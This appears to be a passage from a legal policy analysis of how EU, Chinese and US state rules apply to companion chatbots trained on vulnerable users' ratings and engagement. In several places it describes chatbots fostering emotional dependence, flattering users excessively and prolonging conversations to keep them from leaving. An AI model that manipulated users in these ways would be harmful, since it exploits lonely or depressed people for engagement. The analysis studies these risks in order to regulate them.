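*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b), because anyone may experience it. The article does cover long-term mental impairments, as disabilities. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would therefore not protect the divorced man, but it might protect someone with chronic depression. Elsewhere, the Act does link vulnerability to dependency, as Oxford University Press (2024) notes on its blog, but there it means dependency on public benefits or on the decisions of migration authorities.

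Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the ban on manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behavior and could lead to suicidal behavior. The company doesn't have to intend any of this for the ban to apply. The manipulative objective can also be implicit, meaning that the AI system pursues it without anyone having programmed it. That could describe a chatbot that has learned from ratings to encourage harmful urges.

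Neither ban regulates training data directly, so a company may train on vulnerable users' approval as long as the resulting system doesn't manipulate or exploit people in the ways the Act forbids. Mild flattery would probably be legal even if it reached hundreds of millions of people, because the effect on an individual has to be significant. According to the Commission, a system that disadvantages poor people because of accidental bias in its training data isn't automatically exploiting them, but a provider who knows that the system unlawfully discriminates, knows that serious harm is likely and fails to correct it should count as exploiting them. It is unclear whether this reasoning would extend to a provider who knows that its reward model favors what dependent people crave.

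It could also be hard to show that a system caused the harm. The Commission excludes harm from outside events that a provider can't foresee or control, such as changes in someone's personal life. It requires only a plausible or reasonably likely link between the system and the harm, but researchers have had trouble separating the effects of chatbots from those of a divorce or a lost job.

EU data-protection law applies more directly to training. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing health data and other sensitive information unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which users do not give merely by failing to opt out. A conversation about a diagnosis is clearly health data. A label that marks someone as depressed probably is too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they reveal a sensitive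 fact indirectly. It is less clear whether a record of five hours' use every night reveals anything about a person's health. The GDPR doesn't regulate how heavily developers weight data they may lawfully use.

The EU may loosen these rules. According to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the training and operation of AI models be exempt, under certain conditions, from the ban on processing sensitive data. Developers would still have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. The exemption would therefore cover accidental inclusion more readily than deliberate training on people's crises.

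EU member states agreed on their own position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to streamline AI training. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the plan would weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules remain in force.

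A separate amendment, to the AI Act, gives companies a legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* tracks its progress. A developer might rely on this amendment to check whether its chatbot serves people with depression worse than other people. The same provision probably would not allow a developer to give a particular person's ratings less weight because that person seemed depressed.

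### China's rules on human-like services

China has gone furthest in regulating both dependence and training on conversations. Its Interim Measures took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The final text, which is available in full Japanese translation as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), differs in important ways from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) had published in December:

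| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that are sensitive personal information |
| Detecting dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must warn users in whom they notice signs of excessive dependence |
| Excessive flattery | No specific ban | No catering to users so excessively that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their relationships |

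Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the consent rule the draft's most burdensome operational requirement. Nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on user data by default and let people opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final rule appears to keep that default for conversations without sensitive information. Chinese law treats medical information as sensitive, but a lonely person's small talk may not qualify. The Measures also don't specify whether a rating or a return visit counts as interaction data.

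Of the rules here, the ban on excessive catering comes closest to regulating what chatbots learn from users' approval. Providers also may not make dependence a goal of the service, or prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations would be hard to reconcile with these rules, although the Measures don't mention reward models.

Before launching such a service, a provider must assess its safety and report to the provincial regulator. The assessment covers how the provider handles training data and how long people use the service, so regulators may learn more about heavy use than companies have told the public. But the Measures exclude work assistants, question-answering services and other products without continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*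 (2026). That leaves some doubt about whether they cover general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for both work and company. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

The special protections are for minors and elderly people. Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that this definition of vulnerable groups is too simple and that the rules should also consider people's mental condition. Their proposal would cover more of the people at risk, but providers would have to make more of the sensitive inferences that create the privacy problem.

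### Companion-chatbot laws in US states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind people at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California also requires safeguards against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and sets extra rules for minors, including reminders to take a break. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that several other states have passed similar laws on disclosure and safety.

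Neither New York's law nor California's restricts training on users' conversations or ratings. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to keep chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing it. A company could therefore comply with both laws while training its chatbot to get people to return every day.

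The moral disagreement over respect and exploitation also appears in how the two countries regulate chatbots. Xin (辛, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the two state laws with China's draft and concludes that the American approach lets people decide how close they become to a chatbot, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach takes users' vulnerability into account and aims to protect them more broadly. But the Measures also require training data to conform to "socialist core values", so a government that decides which attachments are unhealthy may also use that power to decide which opinions are unhealthy.

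Washington State's 2023 My Health My Data Act is older than the companion laws but may affect training more. It requires a company to get consent before collecting health data for anything beyond what it needs to provide the requested service. The Act covers mental health data, including conclusions that an algorithm draws from other information. A company that labeled Washington users as depressed to adjust the weight of their ratings would probably need their consent, even if it meant to protect them. The company could argue that improving the chatbot is part of the service they requested, and the Act doesn't specifically address whether training counts.
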